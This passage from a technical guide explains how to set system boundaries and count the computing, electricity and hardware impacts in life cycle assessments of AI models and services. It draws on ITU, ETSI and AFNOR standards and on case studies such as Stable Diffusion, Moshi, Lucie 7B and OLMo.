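A different functional unit can change what falls inside the system boundary. Ligozat and colleagues mention "heating 1m² to 20°C for one year" as a possible unit for a heating system. A thermostat cannot heat a room, so an assessment using this unit must also include the boiler and its fuel. ITU and ETSI likewise base the boundary on what is being compared. To compare two language models, the assessor includes only the AI hardware and software. To compare video calls with and without AI features, the assessor adds the ordinary computing equipment. To compare a smart washing machine with a regular one, the assessor also adds the pumps, valves and motor, though a rough estimate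 based on weight may be enough for those parts.

### Mandatory processes and cut-off rules

The reference text for information technology in general is ITU's Recommendation L.1410, *Methodology for environmental life cycle assessments of information and communication technology goods* (2024). Ligozat and colleagues applied an earlier edition to AI services and sorted the processes as follows.

| Stage | Mandatory | Recommended |
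|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Acquisition | |
| Production | Making and assembling devices; making support equipment | Manufacturer's support activities; construction of sites specific to information technology |
| Use | Running devices and support equipment | Support activities of the operator and the service provider |
| End of life | Preparing equipment for reuse; storage, dismantling and crushing | |

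Support equipment supplies power and cooling. Support activities are the office work around a product, such as marketing, sales and finance.

ITU approved the current edition on 6 November 2024, and ETSI (2025) is its European counterpart. The current edition keeps the same four stages, includes transport and energy supply in all of them, and makes factory construction optional. Its outline of the production stage does not list site construction, which is recommended in the table above. An assessor who wants to claim compliance should therefore take the status of each process from the detailed table in the current edition. Anyone who omits a mandatory process must report and justify the omission.

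L.1410 covers software as well as hardware. Office space and travel increase with the number of developers, and ETSI places both in the production stage. Users of generic operating systems, however, should leave out the impact of developing them, because dividing it among so many users would be very uncertain. L.1801, the Recommendation for AI, requires a company that builds on a foundation model to take a share of the impact of training it, even if the model has many users.

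L.1801 gives little guidance on the boundary itself. The boundary must fit the study's goal and include what the system needs to provide the function in the functional unit. It may cover the whole life cycle, from cradle to grave, or only part of it, such as cradle to gate, which ends when the product is ready to leave its maker. For a model, cradle to gate includes initial training.

The rules on data collection are more specific and cover processes that are easy to forget, such as pre-design surveys and prototypes, validation runs, and the deletion or archiving of data when the system is retired. For open models, an annex adds the network traffic from every download.

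L.1801 uses the cut-off rules from L.1410. ITU and ETSI allow an assessor to leave out a process only if it meets all the criteria for mass, energy and environmental significance. Mass alone would be a poor guide, because a chip weighs very little but takes a lot of energy to make. The omitted processes must also be small in total. If the limit is 5% of the impact, for example, an assessor can't omit six processes of 1% each, because together they account for 6%.

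An assessor has to estimate how much a process contributes before leaving it out as negligible, but the estimate can be crude, and ITU and ETSI accept modelled or published data for it. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* reports that splitting the training text into tokens took 383 hours on 40 processor cores and emitted about 15 kg of CO₂e, less than 0.1% of the 21 tonnes for the whole training campaign. An assessor could safely leave this step out, but the figure doesn't include collecting and storing the text, which are separate processes.

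### Five published boundaries

The studies of MLCA, Moshi and Lucie 7B all apply LCA to creating or running models, but each ends its system boundary at a different point. Beyond these three, *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus et al., 2026) examines machine translation models made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology* (Berthelot, Jay et al.) assesses the image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service.

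| Study | Software tasks counted | Equipment counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morand and colleagues, MLCA tool | One run of a program, such as training | Production and use of servers and graphics cards; energy overheads of the data centre | Data acquisition and storage, networks, buildings, distribution and end of life of equipment |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues, Moshi | Research, failed runs, final training, follow-up experiments | Production, use and some transport of data-centre hardware | Data work, inference, end of life, water for manufacturing, some rented machines |
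| *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* | Data preparation, training, validation | Production and use of servers, storage, power supply and cooling | Terminals, networks, buildings, staff, failed runs, inference |
| Attieh and colleagues, machine translation | Training of the teacher, distillation, inference | Production and use of servers | Terminals, networks, data acquisition and storage, end of life |
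| Berthelot and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Training, inference, web hosting | Production, transport, use and end of life of terminals and servers; an average factor for networks | Data work; earlier model versions, except in one test |

Only Berthelot and colleagues include anything outside the data centre, and none of the five studies counts buildings or staff. Statements of scope also need checking against the results. The Lucie study lists end of life in its scope, but its tables contain no figure for it. Berthelot and colleagues list data management as part of the service but give no formula for it.

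Even inside the data centre, the result depends on which equipment the boundary includes. The section of the supercomputer that trained Lucie emits 417.5 tonnes of CO₂e a year, including hardware production. About 119 tonnes of that, or 29%, comes from making the storage, power and cooling equipment, plus refrigerant leaks and diesel. A boundary around the computing nodes alone would miss these emissions, even if it included all the electricity.

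### Stable Diffusion from the phone to the data centre

Berthelot and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion because its model is open and a public website had offered it since August 2022. Each visitor typed a description and received four images. The researchers divided this service into blocks and calculated three indicators for each: climate change, the depletion of metals and minerals, and primary energy, which is the energy content of the natural resources consumed.

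For terminals, the impact of a visit is the sum, over all types of device, of

*s* × *a* × (*F* + *C* × *G*)

Here *s* is the share of visitors who use that type of device, and *a* is the fraction of the device's active life that the visit takes up. *F* is the impact of making, transporting and disposing of the device, *C* is its lifetime electricity use, and *G* is the impact of one kilowatt-hour from the local grid. If people actively use a laptop for 8,000 hours before discarding it, a three-minute visit takes up 1/160,000 of its active life and accounts for the same fraction of its impacts.

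The network block multiplies the volume of data by an average impact per gigabyte, which includes the user's router. Web servers follow the formula for terminals, except that their electricity is multiplied by PUE to include cooling, and *a* depends on the number of visits instead of time, because one server handles many visitors at once. For training and inference, the impact is the task's own electricity × PUE × *G*, plus *a* × *F* for the GPUs.

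The researchers ran the model on a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, similar to the hardware its developers had used, and measured the electricity with physical meters. Repeating the full training would have cost too much, but each training step uses about the same energy, so they measured a few steps and scaled the result to the number of steps the developers had reported. This gave 12,800 kWh for version 1-4 and 33,900 kWh for version 1-5. One inference used 1.38 Wh.

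The study used two functional units: a single visit with one prompt, and a year of the whole service, in which version 1-4 ran for two months and version 1-5 for ten.

| Indicator | One visit | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 7.84 g CO₂e | 360 tonnes CO₂e |
| Metals and minerals (as an equivalent amount of antimony) | 0.067 mg | 4.64 kg |
| Primary energy | 0.202 MJ | 8.93 million MJ |

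Inference contributed most to carbon emissions and energy use, while terminals caused most of the metal depletion, because much of the impact of manufacturing terminals comes from their screens and batteries. Terminals, networks and web servers together accounted for at least 30% of the impacts and more than 90% of the metal depletion. A boundary around the GPUs alone would therefore have missed at least 108 of the 360 tonnes of carbon and over 4 of the 4.64 kg of antimony equivalent.

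These shares are approximate. The traffic figures come from web-analytics companies, and Berthelot and colleagues assumed that one web server was enough. Their figure for making GPUs is a lower bound, because they adapted a method meant for ordinary processors. A higher figure would increase the model's share of the metals and reduce the 90%. They also assumed the GPUs were active 80% of the time in training and 40% in inference. The exact rate hardly affected the results above 20%, but older studies of data centres found rates of 12% to 18%, which are low enough to matter.

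The single-visit figures need more caution than the yearly ones. Dividing the yearly figures by the single-visit figures gives about 46 million visits for carbon but 69 million for metals. A likely reason is that the single-visit figures spread the impact of training over fewer visits, which would inflate carbon far more than metals. Berthelot and colleagues do report that training accounts for a larger share of the impact of a single visit than of a year's use.

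### Contested cells

Stable Diffusion version 1-5 builds on earlier versions that, as far as Berthelot and colleagues know, never ran as a large-scale service. When they added the training of versions 1-0, 1-1 and 1-2, carbon emissions and energy use rose sharply, even for a full year of service. They left out version 1-3 because versions 1-4 and 1-5 did not directly depend on it. This is a workable rule for earlier versions of a model, but it excludes failed experiments. In their assessment of Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues counted debugging and failed runs, which took almost 14% of the computing. Counting this work is right if the functional unit is the creation of a model, because developers cannot know in advance which experiments will fail. An operator who downloads a finished model should also count a share of its whole development, although the data may be hard to get.

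Data-collection devices are an easier case when they exist only for the service, like the thermostats. The volume of data is a poor guide to how much these devices matter. Ligozat and colleagues point out that a surveillance satellite produces a great deal of data with few devices, while a smart building produces less data with many. Text and photos from the web come from phones and computers that people bought for other reasons, so an assessor can reasonably leave those devices out, but should include the servers that download and store the data.

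The Lucie study excludes the data-centre building because it is more than 50 years old and the impacts of its construction have long since been allocated to past use. That reasoning doesn't apply to a data centre newly built to run AI, for which the assessor should at least estimate the concrete and steel before applying a cut-off.

The Lucie study omits staff, citing a lack of data. This omission probably matters little in a comparison of similar models trained by similar laboratories. But if a city compares a chatbot with a call centre, much of the difference comes from the offices and commuting of the call centre's workers, so the boundary has to include staff on both sides.

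Opinions differ most about whether to include user devices. AI developers can argue that they neither make nor control phones, so counting them doesn't help improve a model. Berthelot and colleagues reply that devices cause a significant share of the impact, and that including them shows how AI services add to the overall use of digital equipment. According to official figures quoted in the Lucie study, user devices caused about 79% of digital greenhouse gas emissions in France in 2020, compared with 16% for data centres and 5% for networks. Both arguments have merit, and the choice should depend on the goal of the study. An engineer choosing between two models on the same server can leave phones out, but a company that publishes the footprint of its service should include them. If the model runs on the phone itself, the phone always belongs inside the boundary because it performs the inference.

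Agents may use equipment that the assessor doesn't know about. During one task, an agent might call a search engine, a database and another company's model. All of these help to deliver the functional unit, so they belong inside the boundary, but their operators may publish no energy figures. The assessor can log the calls, apply a published figure per call where one exists, and mark the rest unknown. Suppose a task takes 50 Wh for the agent's own model and 60 web searches at 0.3 Wh each. The searches add 18 Wh, so an assessment without them misses about a quarter of the 68 Wh total. If someone later adds the agent's footprint to the search engine's, they will count these searches twice.

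### When a narrow boundary is fair

ITU and ETSI allow an assessor to leave out processes that are the same in two systems, provided the goal is to find the difference between the systems. Leaving them out doesn't affect the absolute difference, but it does change the percentage difference. Suppose two image generators emit 5 g and 4 g per visit in the data centre, and phones and networks add 3 g to each. The difference is 1 g whether or not the assessor counts the phones and networks. But the second generator emits 20% less than the first if they are left out, and 12.5% less if they are included (7 g against 8 g). A study with a narrow boundary should therefore report grams saved, and nobody should quote its totals as footprints.

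The excluded part must also be the same for both generators. If the second generator is so slow that visitors wait longer and their phones emit another 1.5 g, its total rises to 8.5 g and it becomes the worse choice. An assessor who left out the phones would miss this.

Attieh and colleagues leave out terminals, networks, and the acquisition and storage of data, explicitly assuming that these are equal across the translation systems they compare. This is plausible for terminals and networks, because all their models run on a server and return a translation of the same text. The assumption is weaker for storage, because distillation can require extra files. In one type, the teacher first writes a new set of translations, and in another, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens can be saved. A small model trained directly on the original data needs neither file. The extra storage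 may well be trivial, but then its exclusion should be justified by estimating it and applying a cut-off.

Their results also show that distillation always appears to reduce emissions when the boundary contains only inference, because the student is smaller than the teacher and emits less per token. When the boundary also includes distillation, the student lowers total emissions only after it has produced enough tokens to offset the emissions from distilling it. In one English-to-Icelandic test, a student with 16 million parameters had to produce about 285 million tokens to reach that point. When the server processed translations in much larger batches, the figure rose to 1.18 billion, because batching narrowed the difference in emissions per token between the two models.

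Whether an assessor can leave out the teacher's training depends on the comparison. If the choice is between running the teacher and running its student, both options include that training, so it cancels out. If the student is instead compared with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, only the student needed the teacher, and the teacher's training has to stay inside the boundary. The two small models emit the same amount per token, so the student never offsets the emissions from training the teacher, however many people use it, and better translations are the only reason to choose it.

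## Counting the computing in data work, training and inference

The assessor quantifies every process inside the boundary, measuring computing usually in GPU-hours and storage by the amount of data and how long it is kept. These figures come from logs, which the assessor collects one software phase at a time, and most of the difficulty is in finding work that nobody logged.

Published phase lists differ. The four phases used so far, from data work to inference, match a list that Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues at Facebook proposed in 2022 and that López-Rauhut and colleagues adopt. AFNOR instead divides a project's life into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. An eighth stage, continuous validation, applies only to systems that keep learning in service and includes their incremental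 training. AFNOR puts other training, including retraining by distillation or compression, in design and development. It splits inference between verification and validation, when testers run the model, and operation and monitoring, when users run it.

The data life cycle has its own lists of stages. AFNOR's list has nine, and the one in the standard ISO/IEC 8183 (2023) has ten, including model development and system operation. An assessor who added AFNOR's system stages to ISO/IEC's data stages would count model development twice. It is safer to label each computing job once, by its purpose, and regroup the labels later to fit whichever list a reader wants.

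### Data work

Data work begins with the devices that produce the data. If cameras or sensors exist only for the model, the assessor records how many there are and how long they last. Servers then download or receive the data, ordinary processors clean and convert it, and people label examples on their own computers. AFNOR's nine steps are specification, collection, verification, preprocessing, storage, transfer, updating, archiving and destruction. The last three are easy to forget because they often happen after the model is finished.

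Processor-hours measure cleaning well but not storage, which occupies disks even when no program is running. Storage is better measured in terabyte-months. Three copies of a 100 TB dataset kept for ten months come to 3,000 terabyte-months. The total also depends on the file format. Kyutai trained its speech model, Moshi, on 7 million hours of audio. At the rates used earlier, one copy would fill about 800 TB uncompressed (115 MB an hour) or about 100 TB compressed. The study of Moshi excludes data work, so the real storage is unknown.

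Developers often augment a dataset by adding altered copies of its examples, such as cropped photos. AFNOR notes that they can do this once and store the results, or do it during training, when the processors repeat the work several times and store nothing. Augmentation during training shows up only as extra processor time in the training log.

Producing synthetic data, which other models write, can take more computing than all the other data work combined. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating and filtering synthetic data for OLMo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 4.9 million GPU-hours, while the final training runs took 1.5 million. These hours are not equivalent, because the data came from AMD processors that drew about 200 watts per unit counted as a GPU, while the training ran on Nvidia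 H100s, which draw about 600 watts for similar work. The two jobs used nearly equal amounts of electricity at the GPUs, roughly 970 MWh for the data and 930 MWh for the final runs. A log should therefore record the type of GPU as well as the hours.

A developer who downloads a synthetic dataset will not find the computing used to produce it in their own logs. The assessor has to ask the dataset's publisher or mark the entry as unknown.

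### Where Moshi's computing went

The study of Moshi by López-Rauhut and colleagues is unusually detailed because Kyutai handed over its training logs. Moshi has four modules:

- Helium, a text-only language model that provides the starting parameters for the main model
- Mimi, a tokeniser that converts sound into tokens and back
- a speech generator that produces artificial conversations for training
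- the main model, with 7 billion parameters, which listens and speaks

The logs cover 3,534 training runs over nine months. They leave out Helium, for which Kyutai supplied only the totals for development and final training. The whole project took 3.26 million GPU-hours. All the counted work ran on identical servers with eight H100s each, so the hours are comparable.

| Purpose | Share of computing |
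|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned ideas | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | Almost 14% |
| Ablation and safety studies | 11% |
| Final training | Under 4% |

In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one part of a model and retrain it to see what that part contributes. Kyutai did most of this work after training the final model, and it used about three times as much computing as the final training run. A count that ended with that run would leave out most of the computing used for ablations.

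Testing also takes place within training runs. Adjusting the parameters accounted for 90% of the computing, and the other 10% went on periodic checks of the unfinished model, including generating speech samples for people to judge.

The share that went to final training varies widely between modules:

| Module and training stage | Final run as a share of all computing for that stage |
|---|---|
| Helium | 15.5% |
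| Speech generator, post-training | 10.6% |
| Speech generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Main model, pretraining | 3.9% |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 2.0% |
| Main model, post-training | 0.9% |
| Mimi | 0.9% |

(Pretraining is the long first stage on a large body of data. Post-training and fine-tuning then adapt the model to conversation, using smaller datasets.)

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to novelty. Helium is a fairly standard language model, so its developers could draw on years of published experience, including scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from tests on small ones. They mostly had to search for good settings. Speech-to-speech models had few such guides, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale. The speech generator falls in between because it is a variant of the main model, and its developers started from a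 design that already worked.

These ratios don't include the early experiments with designs for the main model and the speech generator, which took a quarter of the project's computing. Overall, the main model needed around 40 times the computing of its final runs, and Helium about 6.5 times.

Helium took 14% of the project's computing, and its final run used 15.5% of that, or 2.2% of the project's computing. Pretraining the main model took 35%, and its final run used 3.9% of that, or 1.4% of the project's. Together, these two runs make up nearly all of the "under 4%" total.

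An assessor with limited time should start with the longest runs. In the Moshi logs, the 13% of runs that exceeded about one GPU-month account for 89% of the computing. Most of the 1,472 failed runs were short, and only four exceeded one GPU-year, compared with 13 of the 80 ablation runs. The 19 runs that exceeded three GPU-years account for just 30% of the computing, so logging only those would miss most of it.

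The total depends heavily on how the supercomputer's unused capacity is counted. Its 127 servers, or 1,016 GPUs, could provide about 6.7 million GPU-hours in nine months, and Moshi used about half of that. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that the cloud company gave the remaining servers to other customers. If Kyutai had reserved the whole machine, the idle hours would belong to Moshi too, and the number of GPU-hours would roughly double. An assessor should therefore ask for the rental contract as well as the run logs. The study also omits some servers that Kyutai rented elsewhere for three months, for lack of detailed data.

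### OLMo and BLOOM

Moshi is an extreme case. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) examined earlier OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and 459 MWh, and the final runs took 913 MWh. Development accounted for about a third of the combined electricity and about 41% of the combined GPU-hours.

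Even this depends on which models count as final. The 913 MWh include about 84 MWh for models the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting these as development would raise development's share of the electricity from 33% to 40%.

For OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, development took 82.2% of 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Development share |
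|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and choice of data mixture | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

(Mid-training continues pretraining on selected data. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that pass a check.)

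Morrison, Smith and Strubell compare the 82% with an earlier figure of about 50% of total computing. The earlier figure was actually half of final training, so the increase was steeper than they suggest. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The number of stages can explain only part of it, because pretraining alone had a development share of 68.5%, compared with 41% for the earlier models.

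The same study shows why GPU-hours alone are not enough to estimate energy use. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate trial answers while others use the results to adjust the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, each group ran for 2,853 GPU-hours. Including overheads, the generating GPUs accounted for 3,575 kWh and the training GPUs for 768 kWh. In general, the training GPUs were idle about three-quarters of the time because generation was much slower. The assessor should log power as well as time, using free tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi, which Fernandez and colleagues recommend. Readings need to be frequent because power can change quickly. Morrison, Na and colleagues recorded it several times a second and found that it fell from over 600 watts per GPU to just over 100 whenever the program saved a copy of the model.

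Reasoning models need much more of this generation. After the stages that both versions share, training the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length, took 17 times as much electricity as training Instruct. Generating trial answers accounted for 87% of that electricity, since the answers averaged over 10,000 tokens. Still, the extra training for Think used only about 98 MWh, compared with 1,423 MWh for the final pretraining run.

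For comparison, final training took 31% of the computing for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, according to López-Rauhut and colleagues. This figure covers only the part of the project that ran on the same cluster as the final run.

| Project | Final share | Total divided by final | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, up to 13 billion parameters | 67% | 1.5 | Electricity |
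| BLOOM | 31% | 3.2 | Computing, on one cluster |
| OLMo 3 | 18% | 5.6 | GPU-hours, without synthetic data |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | GPU-hours, without data work |

Part of the spread comes from record-keeping. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so its logs cover nearly all the computing used to develop the model. An established laboratory reuses ideas and code from earlier projects, whose computing doesn't appear in the new model's logs.

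If a developer discloses computing only for the final training run, the assessor can multiply that figure by a factor from a similar project. A factor of 1.5 to 6 is defensible on this evidence for a conventional language model, but a novel design may need a much larger one. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final runs make up 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies, which implies a factor of 4 to 10. That estimate covers spending across whole companies, so it may not fit any single model.

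### From a server to a request

Operators seldom measure the computing used for a single answer directly, but they can estimate it by dividing the total GPU-hours that the service occupied over a period by the number of requests it answered. The period should cover at least a week, so that it includes quiet nights and weekends.

The chatbot from earlier uses 0.2 GPU-hours per 1,000 answers. Suppose this figure comes from an operator that reserves 100 GPUs day and night, or 2,400 GPU-hours a day, for a chatbot that gives 12 million answers a day. In a laboratory test, the same GPU might produce 10,000 answers an hour when it always has enough requests, or 0.1 GPU-hours per 1,000. An assessor who used the laboratory figure would leave out half of the hardware, which is the spare capacity the operator needs for busy hours and breakdowns.

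An assessment should measure electricity separately from computing time, because an idle GPU draws less power than a busy one. It should also count servers that never run the main model, such as those that distribute requests, check prompts for abuse or stand by in another region.

The laboratory figure depends heavily on batching, or processing several requests together. A GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and one reading can serve the whole batch. Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the effect on a single H100 GPU running the serving program SGLang. They sent it 2,400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Prompts averaged 225 to 250 tokens and answers 190 to 230. The table converts their totals into watt-hours per 1,000 requests.

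| Model | One request per second | Eight per second | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 67 | 15 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 149 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 139 | 21 | 4.6 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 161 | 24 | 14 |

The rate at which requests arrived affected electricity use per request more than model size did. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 20 times as much electricity per request at the slowest rate as when all the requests arrived together in a full batch. At one request per second, the 1-billion-parameter Llama used nearly five times as much as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo did in the full batch. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters increased electricity use per request by 83% in the full batch but only 8% at the slowest rate.

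These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute figures. The measurements cover only the GPU's active work, not the server's other components or the power needed to keep a model loaded between requests. The last column applies to jobs that can wait, such as translating an archive overnight. A chatbot's users expect an immediate reply, so its figures will usually fall between those in the other two columns.

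### Length, reasoning, retrieval and agents

Requests also differ in size. A GPU can process the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, so an output token usually takes longer than a prompt token. A simple model is

GPU time per request = *p* × prompt tokens + *q* × output tokens

The assessor can estimate *p* and *q* by running the server at a typical load with prompts and answers of different lengths. The formula is reliable only within the range of lengths tested, because each token takes more computation when the text before it is very long.

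Suppose *p* is 0.1 milliseconds and *q* is 1.5 milliseconds for the chatbot, both including a share of the spare capacity. A typical request has 1,200 prompt tokens and 400 output tokens, so it takes 0.12 + 0.6 = 0.72 seconds of GPU time. A thousand of them take 720 seconds, or 0.2 GPU-hours, as before. The same rates give rough figures for more complicated requests.

| Request | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | GPU time |
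|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1,200 | 400 | 0.72 s |
| With retrieval | 4,200 | 400 | 1.02 s |
| With reasoning | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3.12 s |
| Agent, 20 calls, with stored history | 10,700 | 8,000 | 13.1 s |
| Agent, 20 calls, without stored history | 119,000 | 8,000 | 23.9 s |

With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages, here 3,000 tokens, to the prompt. The GPU log captures the longer prompt but probably not the search, which may run on separate servers. Building the search index and updating it when the documents change belong under data work.

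A reasoning model's hidden steps also count as output tokens, so the assessor should take token counts from the server, not from the visible text. In the example, 1,600 hidden tokens make the request more than four times as long.

An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call usually includes the history of the task so far. In the example, every call adds 500 tokens to the history, 400 written by the model and 100 returned by a tool. If the server reprocesses the whole history each time, the 20 calls take 33 times as long as one plain answer. If it keeps the processed history in memory, they take 18 times as long. An estimate based only on the number of calls would be 20 times as long in both cases.

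Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, estimate from published data, without making measurements, that agents use one to several orders of magnitude more energy than a single pass, depending on the number of calls. The example is near the bottom of their range, and several orders of magnitude would take hundreds or thousands of calls. Such tasks exist, but the number of calls varies so much that an average multiplier for "agents" would be of little use. The operator should give each task an identifier and attach it to every model call, tool call and retry, including those made by any other agents the first one starts. Without the identifier, the operator can't tell from the log how many tasks the calls completed.

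### Video

Video generation needs far more computing per request than text. *UN Scientists*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports UN figures that compare the energy used by different AI tasks with that of basic text classification, such as spam filtering. A typical chat query uses about 200 times as much energy as one classification, and an image can use 1,450 times as much. A short video can use as much energy as 200,000 classifications, or about 1,000 chat queries.

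"A short video" is too vague for an inventory entry, because energy use can rise faster than video length. Tangermann reports in *Kee the Microwave Running* that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face found that doubling a clip's length quadruples its energy use. If that holds, one 12-second clip uses four times as much energy as a 6-second clip, while two 6-second clips use only twice as much. The assessor should log each clip's length as well as the total, along with the model, resolution and frame rate.

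The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a study by the climate consultancy Carbon Trust. The consultancy's summary, *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*, gives about 50 to 100 g of CO₂e for a 5.4-second clip from one model at 720p on the US grid. This figure includes inference, hardware production and a share of training. It depends heavily on the model, its training emissions and the video settings.

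The number of attempts may matter even more. In the Carbon Trust's case study, a production team generated over 2,000 videos for one short scene in a streaming series. If each had the same impact as the 5.4-second clip, the scene would account for 100 to 200 kg of CO₂e. The team may have used other models and settings, so this is only a rough estimate. A figure per clip is still a poor guide to the impact of a finished scene. The log should include every rejected clip, and the functional unit should be the footage that the production uses.

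### Retraining during deployment

Operators may retrain a model after it goes into service to add new knowledge, correct faults or adapt to changes in the data. Each round can involve new data, trial runs and tests as well as the retraining run, so a log of the retraining run alone would be incomplete. Ecolab recommends that developers define criteria that justify retraining. Assessors could also use these criteria to predict how often it will happen.

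How much retraining adds to the total, relative to inference, depends on traffic. At 12 million answers a day, the chatbot uses 876,000 GPU-hours a year for inference. Four rounds of retraining at 5,000 GPU-hours each would add 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 2%. A specialised version with one-hundredth of the traffic would use 8,760 GPU-hours a year for inference at the same efficiency, so the same four rounds of retraining would use more than twice as much computing as inference.

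## Counting hardware production, use and end of life

To convert GPU-hours into environmental impacts, an assessor needs to know how much electricity each hour used and what share of the impacts of making and disposing of the hardware to assign to it. Electricity use is easier to determine because meters can measure it. Manufacturers publish little about production, and little is known about what happens to GPUs after their owners discard them.

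### Measured and estimated power

In the standard formula for emissions from running hardware, Morand and colleagues split power into three terms:

emissions = carbon intensity × PUE × (processor power + GPU power + memory power) × time

For example, a server whose GPUs draw 5.3 kW and whose processors and memory draw 0.2 kW uses 550 kWh in a 100-hour job. With a PUE of 1.25, the data centre takes 688 kWh from the grid. If the grid emits 400 g of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, the job emits 275 kg.

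Power figures can come from a wattmeter, from sensors in the chips or from an estimate. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2024), in *Integrating carbon footprint information in research papers*, call wattmeters feasible in theory but impractical, partly because a meter on a server cannot easily separate one program's power use from that of the others running there. Tools such as CodeCarbon read the sensors, using the RAPL interface for processors and memory and NVML for Nvidia's GPUs. Tools such as Green Algorithms estimate power by multiplying each chip's thermal design power (the heat its cooling must be able to remove under sustained load) by a usage factor. This method works before a job runs, or years later if nobody kept readings, but the result depends heavily on the usage factor.

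Morand and colleagues estimated that training BERT, an early language model, used 1,500 kWh, close to the 1,507 kWh that Strubell and colleagues had reported. The match is less impressive because Morand and colleagues took their usage factor of 0.75 from Strubell's own power readings. If they had assumed full rated power, their estimate would have been about a third higher than Strubell's figure.

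Parts that the formula leaves out can cause a larger error. López-Rauhut and colleagues started their estimate for Moshi from the server's maximum power of 10.2 kW. They assumed that the eight GPUs drew 95% of their rated 700 W each, or 5,320 W in total, the lightly used processors 35 W and the 32 memory modules 126 W. They then subtracted the rated power of these parts from the server's maximum and assigned the remaining 3,774 W to the fans, network cards, drives and motherboard. On these assumptions, the formula's three terms would miss 41% of the server's electricity.

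The leftover figure is probably too high, since it treats a manufacturer's maximum as an average. Metered data from the Jean Zay supercomputer support this. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* reports that its H100 servers and their storage use 8,512 MWh a year, which comes to about 750 W for each GPU-hour of work, including idle time. The Moshi estimate is 1,157 W, excluding storage outside the server. The two figures should differ somewhat, because Jean Zay's water cooling needs less fan power and its jobs may work the GPUs less hard. Still, an assessor who has only rated power should report a range, and a few days of metering would be better.

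### Idle time and overheads

It is easy to apply the wrong PUE. The Lucie study uses 1.21 for Jean Zay's H100 servers, but its totals for the whole site imply 1.36 (21,864 MWh, including 16,062 MWh for computing and storage). A lower figure is plausible for the H100 servers because they have efficient warm-water cooling, although the study describes their share of the overhead as proportional. Using the site-wide PUE would increase their calculated electricity use by about 13%.

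PUE also excludes equipment that serves the whole cluster. López-Rauhut and colleagues therefore multiply the servers' electricity by 1.11 for shared storage, management and networking, and then by the data centre's PUE of 1.25. Together, the two factors add 39% to the servers' electricity.

The most common omission is idle time. An idle server still counts as computing equipment, so its electricity is in the denominator of PUE and does not raise the ratio. Consumption can be divided into dynamic (used by running jobs), idle (used by servers switched on with no job) and infrastructure (used by everything that stays on when the servers are off). In a test on Jean Zay for the BLOOM language model, the total was 200 kWh, of which 109 was dynamic, 64 idle and 27 infrastructure. Even if all 27 kWh went to cooling and power losses, PUE would be only 200 / 173 = 1.16. Multiplying the dynamic 109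 kWh by 1.16 gives 126 kWh, well short of the 200 kWh total.

MLCA, the tool by Morand and colleagues, multiplies dynamic consumption by 200 / 109, or about 1.83, instead of by PUE. For BLOOM, this adds 19.8 tonnes of CO₂e to the dynamic emissions. The original assessment added 14.6 tonnes because it counted idle consumption but not infrastructure. The ratio comes from one test on one machine, so it would be a poor default for a busy commercial data centre. It also applies only to dynamic consumption, so applying it to a cluster's total electricity use, which already includes idle hours, would count the idle time twice.

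An operator that knows how busy its GPUs are can calculate idle time directly. In Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, an assessment of Nvidia's A100 GPU, the method amounts to

power per working hour = working power + idle power × (1 − *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the share of time that the GPU is working. An A100 draws about 400 W at work and 85 W idle. If it works 65% of the time, each working hour carries 446 W. At 20%, which is possible for a service with few users, each carries 740 W, and nearly half of the electricity goes to waiting.

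### Which electricity?

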